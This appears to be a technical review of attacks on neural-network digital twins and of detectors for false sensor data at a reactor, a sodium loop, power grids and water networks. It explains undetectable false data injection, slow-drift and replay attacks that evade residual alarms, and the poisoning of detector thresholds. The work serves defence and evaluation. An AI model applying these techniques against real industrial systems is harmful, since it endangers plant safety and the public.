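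### How many inputs matter

The team explains the differences between the models using the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Take a model with three inputs that predicts velocity at two points:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity at point A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Velocity at point B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Length of column | 5 | 1 | 1 |

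The length of a column is the square root of the sum of its squares, so for input 1 it is √(9 + 16) = 5. It measures how strongly that input affects the whole prediction. The effective perturbation dimension combines the lengths, s:

d = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

In the example, d = 7² / 27, or about 1.8, so the model behaves roughly as if fewer than two of its inputs mattered. If all three columns had the same length, d would be 3. The team proves that, for small changes and columns that point in unrelated directions, altering the most sensitive input has at least 1/√d of the effect of altering every input. A low d therefore helps an attacker who controls one sensor.

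But d doesn't depend on the overall strength of the response. If every number in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.8, even though an attacker would achieve very little.

The measured values were 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet. With one altered input, POD-DeepONet was the easiest to attack, passing the 20 and 30 percent levels more often than any other model. Altering more inputs added almost nothing, because the model hardly responds to the rest. S-DeepONet's sensitivity is spread over four or five inputs, so an attacker who alters three of them gains much more.

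The number of inputs that matter seems to explain more of the difference between the models than the team's two explanations, which are that POD-DeepONet responds more weakly and that its fixed patterns cap the error. As evidence of the weaker response, the team cites the model's average column length of 0.0003, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the other two. But an average over 102 inputs is bound to be small when only one of them matters. Multiplying each average by 102 and dividing by √d gives an estimate of the model's total sensitivity, and the four results are close together, between about 0.030 and 0.042. The fixed patterns restrict the shape of the predicted field, but the network can still output amounts that are too large.

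The same ranking may not hold for another plant. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) used nine data sets with common sensor faults to test models that estimate unmeasured quantities, and found that the models' ranking changed substantially from one field of application to another. Rankings under deliberate attack could easily vary as much. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) sets out a common procedure for stress-testing three other neural operators, and developers could adapt it to their own models.

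### A correct answer to a false reading

The Illinois team measured how far a prediction moved, but didn't run a new simulation to find out how far the flow itself would have moved under the altered conditions. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, explains why this matters. If g is the physics simulation, the model's real error on the altered inputs is

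‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖

For a perfect model this is always zero, but the model's prediction still changes whenever the flow does. The search allowed the inlet velocity to drop from 5.0 to 4.25 metres per second, which would slow the flow by roughly 15 percent. A perfect model would predict this slower flow correctly, but its velocity error by the Illinois measure would be about 15 percent.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* also proves that as a model becomes more accurate, its response to altered inputs approaches that of the real system. The team calls this an impossibility result and concludes that accuracy makes models vulnerable. In Sun's terms, the proof mostly shows that an accurate model responds correctly to its inputs.

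The twin could still mislead the plant's staff, because the predicted field would be wrong for the actual channel. But this is ordinary false data injection, which retraining the model won't fix. An independent flow measurement would help, because nearly all the coolant that enters the channel must also leave it.

S-DeepONet seems to have a different weakness. About half of the successful three-input attacks on it altered only heat-flux values, and these shifted its prediction by 43 percent on average. The true flow probably depends very little on those values, because POD-DeepONet barely responds to them yet is nearly as accurate as the other models on clean data. Most of S-DeepONet's shift is therefore likely to be prediction error. Its recurrent network reads the heat-flux values in order, and the last few influence its output most. A different architecture or better training could remove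 this fault.

Sun's experiments also suggest that the Illinois search could miss some of the worst errors, because it maximizes the change in the prediction rather than the error itself. On a standard equation for viscous flow, an attack that maximized this change produced a real error of 0.099, while one that used the simulation at every step reached 0.726. The second attack requires a simulator and its gradients, which a developer testing their own model is more likely to have than an outsider.

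### Comparing models, and checking the physics

The Illinois team proposed several defences but tested none. One is to run different architectures side by side, because changes designed for one model fooled the others in only 2 to 36 percent of trials. However, the percentages suggest that three of the four rows in this comparison are based on about 8, 11 and 17 attacks. The attacks in those rows also failed nearly nine times out of ten on the model they were designed for, so their failure on other models is weak evidence that using different architectures helps.

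Whether comparing models can expose an attack depends on which inputs each one uses. POD-DeepONet would barely react to altered heat-flux values, so a large disagreement between it and S-DeepONet would expose the attack. The comparison would not expose a false inlet velocity, because both models' predictions would follow it.

The team also suggests checking the inputs and outputs against conservation laws. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested a similar idea on sensors that count people. The numbers entering and leaving each area have to balance, so an attacker who controlled only one or two sensors had little room to mislead the twin without upsetting that balance. The check gave only partial protection against an attacker who controlled many sensors, up to a third of the total. A coolant loop has fewer sensors than a city, so a third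 of them might be only a few.

### Training a model to follow the physics

The following month, three members of the Illinois collaboration, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), tested a defence in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*. They used a simple one-dimensional flow equation instead of the heat exchanger, and this time measured the error against a new simulation of the altered input. The attack added a smooth bump across roughly 20 of the 64 input points.

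Their defence has two parts. During training, software repeatedly attacks the model, runs simulations at the weak points it finds and adds the correct answers to the training data. A small autoencoder in front of the model, which compresses the 64 inputs to 32 numbers, should also remove some of the attacker's changes. Each version had the same budget of 600 simulations:

| Model | Error on clean data (%) | Error under attack (%) |
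|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| Training with random bumps | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Autoencoder only | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Targeted simulations only | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Targeted simulations and autoencoder | 1.21 | 0.83 |

The improvement is large, but in the last row the worst error under attack is lower than the error on clean data. That shouldn't happen, because the attacker may choose a bump of almost zero height. Either the search failed to find the worst bump or the two figures come from different test inputs. Roy and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran each experiment once. They also used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so a different kind might cause larger errors.

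When developers train a flow model on altered inputs, they need the correct solutions for those inputs. With a classifier, they can usually alter an input slightly and keep the old label. But when Sun paired randomly altered inputs with the original solutions to the viscous-flow equation, a later attack increased the model's loss nearly five times as much as it did without adversarial training. Training with solver-guided attacks and newly computed solutions cut the increase by two-thirds compared with the model without adversarial training, and by more than four-fifths for flow through porous material. This method needs a lot of computing time and memory, and Sun hasn't shown that it works for three-dimensional flow. It also made predictions for porous material less accurate on ordinary data.

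*StablePDENet* (2026) also trains neural operators on attacked inputs to reduce how much they amplify changes. That would suit S-DeepONet's response to heat flux, but a model that responded too weakly to inlet velocity would be wrong whenever the flow actually changed. Developers also need training simulations they can trust, since *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* identifies shared archives of simulation data as a likely place for an attacker to plant a trojan.

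### Limits that hold for every allowed input

These tests show only the worst input that someone found, whereas a certificate is a mathematical guarantee for every input within stated limits. The simplest method calculates how much each unit's output can vary when its inputs vary within a given range. If a unit computes 2x − 3y, and x and y may each vary by 0.1, its output can vary by at most 0.5. The software repeats this for each layer until it has a range for the final prediction.

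Earlier methods gave guarantees only at the points of a fixed grid. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) shows how this can fail by constructing an input change that is zero at all eight grid points but shifts the output everywhere by 0.1. The paper's own method also covers the points in between. For input changes of up to 0.001, its best guaranteed ranges were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the ranges found by random sampling, which is close enough to be useful.

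This method would be hard to apply to the Illinois models. The certified networks had only one or two main layers, and the guarantees loosen exponentially as layers are added, because the calculation assumes the worst case in each layer can happen at the same time. Hsiang and colleagues therefore didn't attempt a guarantee against altered inputs for an eight-layer weather model. The Illinois search also made far larger changes, often a standard deviation or more. The method also requires an input known at every point along the boundary, but a plant has readings from only a few sensors. Engineers would have to draw a curve through those readings, and the guarantee would apply only to that curve.

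Developers can instead build the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks with a fixed maximum sensitivity. If that maximum is 2, an input change of size 0.1 can't move the output by more than 0.2, and checking this takes no longer than an ordinary prediction. A coolant model's maximum has to be at least as high as the sensitivity of the real flow, so the limit can prevent an exaggerated response to a false reading, but the model will still respond as if the reading were true.

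## Detecting false signals at Purdue's reactor and Argonne's sodium loop

Something other than the coolant model has to catch false readings. Two American teams have tested detection software on measurements from working facilities. Purdue University used its research reactor, PUR-1, and Argonne National Laboratory used a molten sodium loop with no nuclear fuel. Purdue's software labelled 96 to 98 percent of the data correctly during replay attacks, while Argonne's four detectors ranged from moderately useful to little better than guessing. Purdue's attacks were much easier to spot, which probably explains much of the gap.

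### What Purdue's twin can move

Purdue's PUR-1 reactor dates from 1962. It is licensed to run at up to 10 kilowatts, about the heat of four electric kettles, and is cooled by the natural circulation of pool water. Purdue converted it to digital control in 2019. The American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025) describes it as the only facility the NRC has licensed for a fully digital safety and control system. The controller handles more than 2,000 quantities, so researchers have the real operating data that most nuclear studies lack.

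The twin that Theos and colleagues described in August 2026 is only partly two-way. Data leave the reactor through a data diode, which passes information in only one direction, so the twin can't send anything to the reactor's own controls. Its commands go to a separate testbed in the same pool, where a motor moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil, which slightly changes the reactor's power. In Kritzinger and Karner's terms, the system is a twin of the auxiliary rod but a shadow of the reactor's three control rods.

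Operators can use the twin to forecast the effect of a rod movement before they make it. From the same screen, they can also apply its recommendations to the testbed or let an automatic controller move the auxiliary rod to follow a chosen power level. The most advanced controller works within limits on power, reactivity (here, how much a rod movement speeds or slows the chain reaction) and the rate of power change. The reactor's own control system and licensed operators retain control of the three control rods, and the protection system can scram the reactor regardless of the twin's output.

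An auxiliary rod also made the first remote power change possible. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced the experiment in July, and Patel's September article appears to describe the same one. The experiment linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. The team began with a conventional control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error. Together, the loop and the model smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand.

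According to Idaho National Laboratory's announcement, the reactor's safety systems had final control throughout. The announcement doesn't describe what the licensed operators did, but NRC rules require one at the controls whenever a reactor is running, so "remote" here shouldn't be taken to mean "unattended".

Unlike the Georgia Tech testbed, this arrangement gives an attacker a complete path from false data to a real change in reactor power. The effect is limited because the path leads only to one weak rod in a very small reactor. The risk would be much greater at a power plant that let a twin control its main rods.

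### How closely the twin follows the reactor

Theos and colleagues compared the twin's power estimates with the reactor's instruments while operators twice raised power to 10 percent, then to 65 percent, and returned it to zero. The average difference was 9.2 percent, which just meets the team's own requirement of better than 90 percent accuracy. For the distribution of neutrons in the core, the twin's surrogate model differed by an average of 3.62 percent from the detailed simulation but by 17.81 percent from gold-foil measurements. The comparison with measurements is the better guide to how well the surrogate describes the actual reactor.

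These errors limit which false readings the twin can be used to detect. If its power estimate is often off by 9 percent, comparing the two won't reveal a false reading that is off by 3 percent.

The twin updates once a second to match the reactor's controller. Encrypting, sending and decrypting the data took about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 for everything else. The main calculations fit within that time, but drawing the three-dimensional neutron map sometimes took longer. Encryption therefore seems fast enough at this scale. It stops an attacker from rewriting data on the way to the twin, but it doesn't help if a reading was already false before encryption.

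### Detectors that learn from known attacks

Purdue's earlier detectors learned from examples of attacks. In a study for the NRC, *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) recorded one normal state of PUR-1 and 13 abnormal ones. The abnormal states included denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network so that genuine data can't get through, and false data injection. The team trained three classifiers, each combining the votes of many decision trees, and scored them by F1, which is high only when a classifier catches most events and most of its alarms are right.

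On test data from the original experiments, the three classifiers scored between 99.7 and 100 percent. On new events, which included additional falsified signals, the classifier that separates normal from abnormal operation fell to 86 percent and missed 361 samples. A second fell to 34 percent and produced 5,981 false positives. The third, which recognises denial-of-service attacks, stayed at 100 percent.

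The near-perfect scores may be partly due to how the team prepared the data. Each sample covered 20 seconds and started one second after the previous one, so neighbouring samples shared 19 seconds of readings. Unless the team put all the samples from each event in either the training set or the test set, many test samples would have been near copies of training samples. The results on new events are a better guide to how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who tries something different.

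### Replaying normal readings during a scram

The group's later detector trains only on normal operation, so it needs no examples of attacks. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, tested it on a replay attack that hides a shutdown. After an operator presses the scram button, the attacker plays back 20 seconds of earlier steady readings five times, so the screens show the reactor still at power for 100 seconds. The attacker already has access to the control network but can't reach the sensors.

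The data came from 47 complete runs of PUR-1, each about an hour and a half long, and 24 scrams. From the 2,000 available signals the team chose nine: three measures of neutrons or power, the positions of the three control rods, and three signals showing whether each rod was moving in, moving out or still. The detector is an autoencoder with a memory for sequences. Every second it takes the last ten seconds of all nine signals, compresses those 90 values to 32 and then reconstructs the original 90. The team trained it first on the complete runs and then on scrams, because training on the runs alone hadn't prepared it for the sudden changes in a scram.

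Vasili and colleagues made six attacks, replaying one signal in the first and six in the last. The table gives the percentage of seconds that the detector labelled correctly at different alarm levels for the rebuilding error:

| Alarm level | Normal data | One signal replayed | Two signals replayed | Six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.10 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
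| 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| 0.20 | 98 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 86 | 91 | 98 |

At the team's preferred alarm level of 0.15, the detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of normal seconds. The scores in the attack columns seem to count every second of the record, since a very low alarm level makes them worse. Each record lasts about 800 seconds and only 100 of them are replayed, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 87.5 percent. The scores of 88 and 86 percent for one replayed signal therefore mean that the detector largely missed the attack.

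This makes the alarm level hard to choose. An engineer with only normal data would see little difference between 0.15 and 0.25, and might well pick 0.25 because it gives slightly fewer false alarms. At that level, the detector would miss most of a single-signal replay. Idaho State's screen for trojan triggers had a similar flaw.

All six attacks also had the same timing and hid the same kind of event, so they test one scenario at six sizes. This scenario favours the detector because few events change a reactor's readings faster than a scram. It is also less dangerous than some others because the reactor is shutting down. A replay that hid a slow rise in power would be more dangerous and probably harder to detect.

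The team left the three signals showing rod movement genuine so that the detector would have data that contradicted the false readings. If an attacker replayed all nine signals, the data would look like ordinary steady operation, apart from small jumps where one recording ended and the next began. A plant could guard against this by sending a few signals to the detector over separate wiring.

### Finding which signals are false

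After an alarm, operators still need to know which instruments they can trust. An earlier Purdue method predicted one important signal from the others and, when the prediction was wrong, looked for the signals responsible, but it could fail if the attacker falsified the predicted signal. Vasili and colleagues instead divide the autoencoder's error among all nine signals using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a total fairly among contributors.

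Suppose a detector has two signals, A and B, and its rebuilding error depends on which of them is false:

| False signals | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Making A false raises the error by 0.08 if B is genuine and by 0.16 if B is already false. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.12. For B the increases are 0.12 and 0.20, so its value is 0.16. The two add up to 0.28, which is exactly the difference between both signals being false and neither being false. With p signals, the general formula averages over every group S that leaves out signal i:

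φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here f is the error when the signals in the group take their observed values and the rest take their expected values. The expected value is usually a signal's long-run average, but that would make no sense during a scram, so the Purdue team used the signal's normal value at each second of a scram.

During the attacks, the values for the power signals rose for about 15 seconds, while the genuine readings would have been falling, and then levelled off in a pattern that repeated along with the recording. The team takes this repetition as a sign of replayed rather than invented data, though an attacker with one long recording could avoid it.

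Vasili and colleagues report that the method correctly identified 95 to 99 percent of each replayed signal's length, but that it identified the replayed signals consistently only after the first 10 seconds. If it missed 10 seconds of a 100-second attack, it could identify at most 90 percent of the attack, so the reported figures probably include seconds of genuine signal that the method correctly did not flag. The delay matters little for a later investigation, but an operator who had just pressed the scram button would want to know sooner.

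The method also requires a prediction of how the plant should behave, to compare with the signals. This is easy to make after a scram, because scrams at PUR-1 all look much alike. There may be no such prediction for an unfamiliar transient.

### Keeping control when data stop arriving

A remotely controlled reactor has to cope with gaps in communication, which can occur without an attack. A simple controller moves the rod according to the difference between measured and desired power, so it has no valid input if the measurement stops arriving.

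The method that Theos and colleagues describe keeps a running estimate of the reactor's state. It includes the number of neutrons and the amount of fission products that will release more neutrons shortly. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements, updates the estimate in two steps:

predicted state = physics model applied to the last estimate

new estimate = predicted state + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

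The gain, K, sets how far each measurement pulls the estimate. When a measurement goes missing, the software skips the second step and uses the prediction alone. This works for a while because the physics of a small reactor is well known, but errors build up until measurements return.

Purdue's more advanced controller uses model predictive control. It estimates the current state from recent data, predicts how power would respond to different rod movements, and picks the best sequence within the limits. Theos and colleagues show that both this controller and a simple one can change reactor power during bursts of data loss.

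False data is a different problem from missing data, however. The filter can detect that a measurement hasn't arrived, but in a replay attack the measurements arrive on time, and each one pulls the estimate toward the false values. An attacker could also block the data to evade a detector that compares measurements with predictions, since it has nothing to compare during a gap.

### Choosing an alarm level

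The difference in brackets is the residual, which Purdue's filter also uses to detect anomalies. For a single signal the test is

g = r² / σ², with an alarm if g > 3.84

where r is the residual and σ is its normal standard deviation. The level of 3.84 comes from the chi-square distribution and gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each reading, if the residuals follow a bell curve. The team can also add a margin to make the test less sensitive.

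If the residual for reactor power normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of full power, the alarm sounds when a residual exceeds 1.96 standard deviations (the square root of 3.84), or 0.98 percent of full power. At one reading a second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means 180 false alarms an hour, though the rate may look acceptable in a research paper.

To get down to one false alarm a day, the chance per reading has to fall to 1 in 86,400. That raises the alarm level to about 4.4 standard deviations, or 2.2 percent of full power. Another way is to keep the original level and require four alarms in a row, which should happen by chance about once every two days. The last column shows how likely each rule is to catch a sudden false shift of 1.5 percent of full power:

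| Alarm rule | False alarms | Chance of catching the shift within 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One residual above 0.98% | 180 an hour | Over 99% |
| One residual above 2.2% | 1 a day | 29% |
| Four in a row above 0.98% | 1 every two days | 52% |

Waiting for several alarms works better here than raising the alarm threshold. The calculation assumes that each second's error is independent of the next, which is optimistic for a real plant, where a slightly sticking valve or a model that is poor at low power can produce large residuals for minutes. Theos and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of alarms over time, partly to distinguish a brief change of power from a persistent fault or attack.

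Testing more signals separately adds false alarms. If nine tests each raise one false alarm a day, operators get nine a day. Purdue's replay detector avoids this by computing one error for all nine signals, but its 3 percent false-alarm rate would still flag 108 seconds an hour. Those seconds probably cluster at startup and shutdown, when the autoencoder's errors are largest, so operators would see fewer separate alarms. At a power reactor running all year, the same rate would flag about 950,000 seconds. If one 100-second attack occurred that year, almost every flagged second would be a false alarm.

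An attacker can also exploit the way the filter follows the measurements by changing them slowly. Suppose the filter predicts steady power and moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each new reading. If the attacker raises the reading by 0.1 percent of full power every second, the residual settles at 0.5 percent, or one standard deviation. After a minute the reading is 6 percent too high, yet each of the two stricter rules in the table would have had at most about a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm. Comparing the reading with another, unaltered power instrument would easily expose the drift. Attackers who know a system's equations can go further and inject false data that leave the residuals unchanged.

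### Argonne's four detectors

Argonne's tests covered many more kinds of attack than Purdue's. The laboratory's sodium loop, the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, reproduces conditions in sodium-cooled reactors at up to about 650 °C. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) took 30 days of data from 214 of the loop's sensors and control settings and altered copies of it. This let them know the genuine values exactly and avoid the danger of attacking equipment full of hot sodium. However, because they used recordings, the tests couldn't show how the loop would respond to a false reading.

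They compared four detectors:

- A change-point detector looks for abrupt shifts in a signal's average or spread.
- A recurrent neural network learns what a normal 25-minute sequence looks like and measures how badly new data fit.
- A dependency detector monitors the 100 strongest relationships between pairs of sensors and looks for ones that break.
- An autoencoder compresses the readings to four numbers and rebuilds them.

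The paper gives the number of attack scenarios as twelve in one place and fifteen in another. Its list has sixteen entries, but two seem to be the same attack. Fifteen fits the total of 300 experiments, since fifteen scenarios with four detectors and five levels of severity make 300.

Blakely and colleagues report AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacked from clean data. They don't report detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed alarm level, which a plant would need. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that the scores for clean and attacked data follow bell curves of equal width. The last column uses that assumption, so it is an estimate and not a result from the paper:

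| Detector | Mean AUC | Attacked readings caught at a 5% false-alarm rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Change points | 0.785 | 30% |
| Recurrent network | 0.636 | 12% |
| Broken dependencies | 0.621 | 11% |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 | 9% |

The paper sets its working alarm levels loosely. The change-point and dependency detectors use the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about one normal reading in 20 would raise an alarm. The two neural networks use the 85th percentile, which raises that to about one in seven. At one reading a second, the 85th-percentile level would produce 540 false alarms an hour.

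### Which attacks got through

The easiest attacks to detect were those that broke physical relationships between sensors, with an AUC of 0.903, and those that added temporary temperature spikes, with 0.812. The abstract instead ranks attacks on several sites at once first, at 0.739, which doesn't match these figures. Replayed data scored 0.643. Readings transplanted from another facility scored only 0.611 because they kept realistic relationships with one another.

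The hardest scenario, at 0.592, gradually rounded off the readings and added noise, which looks like an ageing sensor. Such an attack is hard to recognise because maintenance staff see ageing sensors all the time and would have no reason to suspect an attacker. It wears down the staff's trust in their instruments rather than pushing the plant toward a particular state, and they might end up ignoring a genuine warning.

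For most scenarios, Blakely and colleagues found little connection between an attack's severity and its detection, although larger attacks should be easier to detect. In two cases, larger attacks seemed harder to detect, with correlations of −0.280 and −0.245. But each scenario had only 20 results, so correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

The data may also have been sampled too slowly to show some of the attacks. The team put all readings on a 30-second grid, and in steady operation the loop's data arrived only once a minute. The weakest version of the delay attack held data back by 0.3 seconds and the second strongest by 15 seconds, both shorter than the gap between samples. The weakest replay lasted 18 seconds. If some of these attacks left almost no trace in the data, no detector could have found them, and the average scores would understate how well the detectors work.

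An autoencoder did well at Purdue but worst of all the methods at Argonne. The Purdue model had nine related signals, a reading every second and a scram to detect. Argonne's compressed 214 values from many parts of a plant into four numbers, without using the order in which they arrived. Purdue averages the error over all its signals, which dilutes an attack on one of them. Argonne takes the largest error from any sensor, so one noisy instrument can mask an attack elsewhere. Neither approach is right for every attack, and a plant could reasonably run both.

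### Diagnosis from physical laws

All four Argonne detectors learn from past data what is normal. A physics-based diagnostic starts from equations that must hold in any condition, such as the balance of heat:

heat added = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If a heater puts 100 kilowatts into sodium flowing at 2 kilograms per second, the sodium should warm by about 39 °C. Suppose an attacker raises the flow reading to 2.4 kilograms per second. The energy balance then predicts a rise of about 33 °C, but the thermometers still show 39 °C, a residual of more than 6 °C. If other balances that don't use the flow meter still hold, the flow reading is probably the false one. The pattern of failed and intact balances identifies the faulty reading without attack examples or Shapley values.

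The dependency detector might catch the same attack, because it has learned that flow and temperature normally move together. But a learned relationship can fail when operators run the loop in a new way, whereas the heat balance still applies. The physics-based method, however, needs enough sensors to close each balance, good figures for heat lost through the insulation, and an allowance for transients, when the pipes absorb or release heat.

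Blakely and colleagues leave physics-based detection to future work, so there is no direct comparison on the sodium loop. Purdue's Kalman filter is already partly physics-based, since its predictions come from reactor physics.

### Can an attacker fool the detector too?

Neither team tested an attack on its own detector, but there is good reason to expect that some would work. An attacker with a copy of an autoencoder could use the gradient methods that fooled the Idaho fault classifier to lower the autoencoder's reconstruction error on false signals. Purdue has published its code with sample data, which lets other researchers check the results but also gives an attacker a good starting point for making such a copy.

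An attacker could also poison the training data, since both teams assume that their recordings of normal operation are genuine. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm level at the 95th percentile of the errors in those recordings, and an attacker has altered 5 percent of the data so that its errors are larger than any genuine error. The 95th percentile then rises to the largest genuine error. For a 30-day recording, the attacker would need to alter a day and a half of data. The engineer would probably be pleased, since genuine data would no longer cause false alarms, but any attack with errors below the new level would not trigger an alarm.

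The change-point detector was Argonne's best detector, and it has no neural network to attack. But it keeps updating its baseline for normal readings, so an attacker who changes a signal slowly enough could shift the baseline without being detected.

As with trojan defences, the fairest test would be an attack by a separate team that knows the design. At Purdue, the attackers should be free to replay all nine signals. The developers would set the alarm level beforehand, using only normal data, then report how many attacks they caught and how many false alarms occurred in a week of normal operation.

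The detector's data source may matter more than its design. Purdue's detector runs alongside the twin in a separate building and receives its data through the one-way link. In the replay scenario, the attacker falsifies the signals before they reach that link. The link keeps a compromised twin from sending commands to the reactor, but both the twin and the detector still receive the false readings.

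## Power grids and water plants: false data that fits the physics

The detectors at Purdue and Argonne raise an alarm when readings disagree with a model or with one another. An attacker who knows how the readings are related can change several of them together and keep the false set as consistent as the genuine one. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved that such an attack can shift a control centre's estimate of the grid's state without changing the residual, which is the difference between the measured readings and those the estimate predicts.

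### A false state with the same residual

Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so software estimates the state of the grid from the available meters, much as a twin estimates conditions between a reactor's sensors. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid and e is meter error. H is a table showing how each reading depends on each part of the state. The software chooses the estimate, x̂, that fits the readings best:

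x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The weights, W, give accurate meters more influence. The software then computes the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if its length (the square root of the sum of squares) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors. These are the changes the meters would show if the state had really shifted by c. Putting Hc through the formula for x̂ gives c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

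(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false data cancel out. If the genuine readings passed the test, the false ones will too, however large c is.

Take three substations, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines, with a meter on each line. In the linear model, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The state therefore has two unknowns, and the third meter provides a check. The meters are equally accurate, flows are in megawatts, and the alarm sounds when the residual is longer than 3:

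| Readings | A–B | B–C | A–C | Estimated A–B flow | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 31 | 20 | 48 | 30 | 1.7 |
| A–B raised by 12 | 43 | 20 | 48 | 38 | 8.7 |
| A–B and A–C raised by 12 | 43 | 20 | 60 | 42 | 1.7 |

Changing one meter sets off the alarm, but changing two makes the control centre estimate that the A–B line carries 42 megawatts instead of 30, with no change in the residual. The attacker can also exploit the threshold's tolerance for meter error. For example, raising the A–B reading alone by 2 would increase the residual to 2.9, just below the alarm level.

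### What the attacker needs, and what a protected meter does

The attacker has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out in the 2011 journal version that maintenance and breakdowns often change the layout, and that normally only the control centre has the current layout. The attacker also has to control every meter that needs a false value, or intercept its data before they reach the estimator.

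An attacker can succeed by changing the readings of only a few meters. In a standard test grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, 10 meters were usually enough to shift one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount. So few are needed because each part of the state affects only the meters near it, which makes most of the numbers in Hc zero. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) uses the layout of a grid to look for the smallest set of meters that allows an undetectable attack. A defender could use the same calculation to decide which meters to protect first.

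If the attacker can't alter the A–C meter, the attack in the last row of the table is impossible. But the attacker could instead raise the A–B reading by 12 and lower the B–C reading by 12, which would keep their sum the same and consistent with the A–C reading. Ruling out every undetectable attack on this grid requires protecting two meters, one for each unknown.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable attack. The defender must therefore protect at least n meters, or about 300 of the 1,122 in the test grid, and must choose them so that their readings determine the whole state.

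Defending a single quantity requires protecting far fewer sensors. A protected A–B meter prevents any undetectable shift in the estimated A–B flow, even if the attacker controls everything else. Where three thermometers measure the same coolant, its temperature is the only unknown, so one protected thermometer exposes any large false shift in the other two.

The 2009 proof applies to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) extend the argument to the full alternating-current equations. They show that a residual test may fail to distinguish false data from genuine data if the false data obey those equations, and they conclude that grids also need other defences.

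As with a reactor twin, a false estimate harms a grid only if a person or a controller acts on it. *Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (2026) simulated a 14-bus grid, where false data mainly distorted the voltages operators saw and left the real grid largely unchanged. Attacks that blocked the control system's data disturbed the grid more. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced operators may notice something is wrong.

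### Hiding an attack on a water network

Water networks have fewer simple equations linking their sensors than power grids do, so researchers have trained detectors on normal data to learn how the readings relate. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker already disrupting the water supply could hide the disruption by falsifying the readings sent to such a detector.

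The experiments used two data sets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network, with 43 variables recorded every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real testbed in Singapore with tanks, pumps and valves, and the experiments used 82 of its variables, recorded every second. The main detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when its average reconstruction error stayed high for 45 minutes on BATADAL or one minute on WADI. It wrongly flagged about 1 percent of normal readings.

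The team compared three ways of hiding an attack. The first replayed normal readings from an earlier day. In the second, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector repeatedly found the reading with the largest reconstruction error and changed it to a value that fitted better. In the third, the attacker knew only that the plant used this kind of detector, and trained a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones.

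An attacker may not reach every sensor, since pumping stations can be kilometres apart and different controllers run them. Erba and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who could alter only the sensors connected to one controller. The table shows the percentage of readings during attacks that the detector flagged:

| Sensors the attacker could alter | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
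| None | No concealment | 60 | 68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 7 |
| All | Full knowledge of the detector | 14 | 7 |
| All | Attacker's own autoencoder | 14 | 31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 36 | 64 |
| One controller's | Full knowledge of the detector | 34 | 12 |
| One controller's | Attacker's own autoencoder | 34 | 36 |

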